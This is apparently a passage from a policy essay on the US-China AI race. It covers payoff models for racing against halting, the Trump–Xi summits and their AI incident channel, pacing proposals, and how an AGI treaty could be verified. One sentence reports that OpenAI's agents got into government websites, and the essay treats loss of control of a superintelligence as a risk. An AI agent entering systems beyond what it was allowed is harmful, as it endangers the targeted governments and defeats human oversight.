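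A leading country may also lose interest in an agreement. Trump said in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Suppose the US values winning the race at 10, losing the race at −10, losing control at −90, and having no superintelligence at 0. If it has an 80% chance of winning, the expected value of a race in which nobody loses control is (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 10) = 6. The US would then prefer a race to a mutual halt unless the chance of losing control were above about 6%. With an even chance of winning, the expected value would be 0, so any risk of losing control would make a halt better. The lead that Aschenbrenner wants would therefore make Beijing more willing to negotiate and Washington less willing.

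### What Trump and Xi have agreed

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials support such talks because they can show Washington how far China has progressed and where it is vulnerable. It is sensible for the US to seek talks for this reason, but it also gives Chinese negotiators cause to say very little.

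On 21 September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, the official news agency Xinhua reported that the two sides' trade negotiators had also discussed AI. In *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), Xinhua called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", a description that gives readers almost no information. The two presidents then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and planned an agreement to improve communication between their armed forces in a crisis. CBS News found the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page account light on details. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next exchange on AI's risks and benefits was due by November.

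Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met. The line could still be useful. OpenAI's agents have got into an Australian government portal and several American government websites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. If the next target were a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether America had attacked it. A phone call could help if Beijing believed what it heard. The line would be useful even during a race, since it doesn't require either country to slow down.

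Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff. That wording would still allow AI to act autonomously in smaller actions, and it would be hard to check from outside whether a human had made a particular decision.

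In a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed care. He also said that America opposed any "globalist" regulation and would not allow it, Interfax-Ukraine reported. On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but did not explain them. The guardrails are compatible with his opposition to "globalist" regulation if they are a private arrangement between the two governments, or another name for the promise about military decisions.

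Veja reported that the two governments had not yet settled the details of the incident channel at the time of the Shenzhen meeting. Their armed forces have been talking more regularly. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Neither meeting was about AI, but officers who already know each other may find it easier to handle an AI incident. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Nothing they have announced would slow the development of AGI in either country.

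### Pacing and a world AI organisation

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further by proposing three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step and that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

American companies could take the first two steps without China. Independent evaluators would probably make American laboratories safer, and treaty inspectors could later use the evaluators' experience. But Amodei wants to slow down only as far as the American lead over China allows. If China is six to nine months behind, using up the whole lead would gain only that much time.

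China has little reason to like this offer. The US would slow down only while it stayed ahead, and Amodei's company also wants tighter chip controls. Those terms would be much worse for China than the payoff of 3 that each side gets in the game when both hold back. The US could make the offer more attractive by selling China better chips, but that would shrink the lead that makes Amodei willing to slow down.

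China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, and Chinese officials have suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Xi first spoke about it at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in November 2025, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. He said it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". The United States has rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies, and Trump repeated that position in his speech in Shenzhen.

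Xi's description mentions rules and cooperation but no inspectors or limits on the most powerful systems, so the organisation would do little to prevent a race. Americans can reasonably suspect that a body in Shanghai would increase China's influence over technical standards. But if the United States stays out, China will find it easier to write the rules with other countries.

Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious proposals fail, such as a worldwide moratorium or an international monopoly on advanced AI research. They point out that during the Cold War, America shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment.

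The world-control claim makes sharing alignment methods with China harder to accept. Permissive action links helped Moscow keep control of weapons it already had, but a good alignment method might give Beijing an obedient superintelligence it could not otherwise have. Americans who mainly fear that a Chinese system will escape should want to share the method, while those who mainly fear that the system will obey Beijing may prefer to keep the method secret.

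### What verification would require

In every game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, and it can't punish cheating that it doesn't detect. They conclude that countries can cooperate only if each can reliably check on the other. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of rivals restraining themselves, but this is a poor example because the convention had no inspections that could have exposed the Soviet programme.

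An agreement on AGI would probably start with a register of advanced chips and large data centres, because the biggest training runs need both. Inspectors would then have to check whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and someone would have to look for undeclared sites. If companies can train one model across many distant sites, as some Chinese engineers hope, checking compliance will be harder. Counting chips would also stop working if better algorithms made huge data centres unnecessary.

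How good the inspections need to be depends on how much a government fears being cheated. In the first game, suppose inspectors catch a cheating rival with probability d, early enough for the other country to join the race and get 1 instead of −L. Holding back is then better when

d > 1 − (1 − p) ÷ (p × (1 + L))

If the rival has a 40% chance of cheating, a country with L = 8 needs inspectors who would catch the cheating in time at least 83% of the time. A country with L = 0 would hold back even without inspectors. Believing the world-control claim can therefore make an otherwise acceptable treaty look reckless. The calculation is a little too pessimistic, because good inspections would also make the rival less likely to cheat.

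The hardest part of an agreement may be detecting a violation in time. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI treaties, who points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them. He thinks that building an AGI and "firing" it are the same action, so a country that finds out afterwards can't retaliate. This is too strong if a first AGI needs months to produce a decisive advantage, but even then, yearly monitoring reports would be too infrequent to help.

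Inspections would also expose secrets. People who believe the world-control claim want the strictest checks on Chinese laboratories, but they also have the most reason to keep Chinese inspectors out of American ones. The two countries could limit this problem by letting inspectors measure how many chips a data centre uses, and for how long, without seeing the models. That would still require more openness than Trump said he wanted in September.
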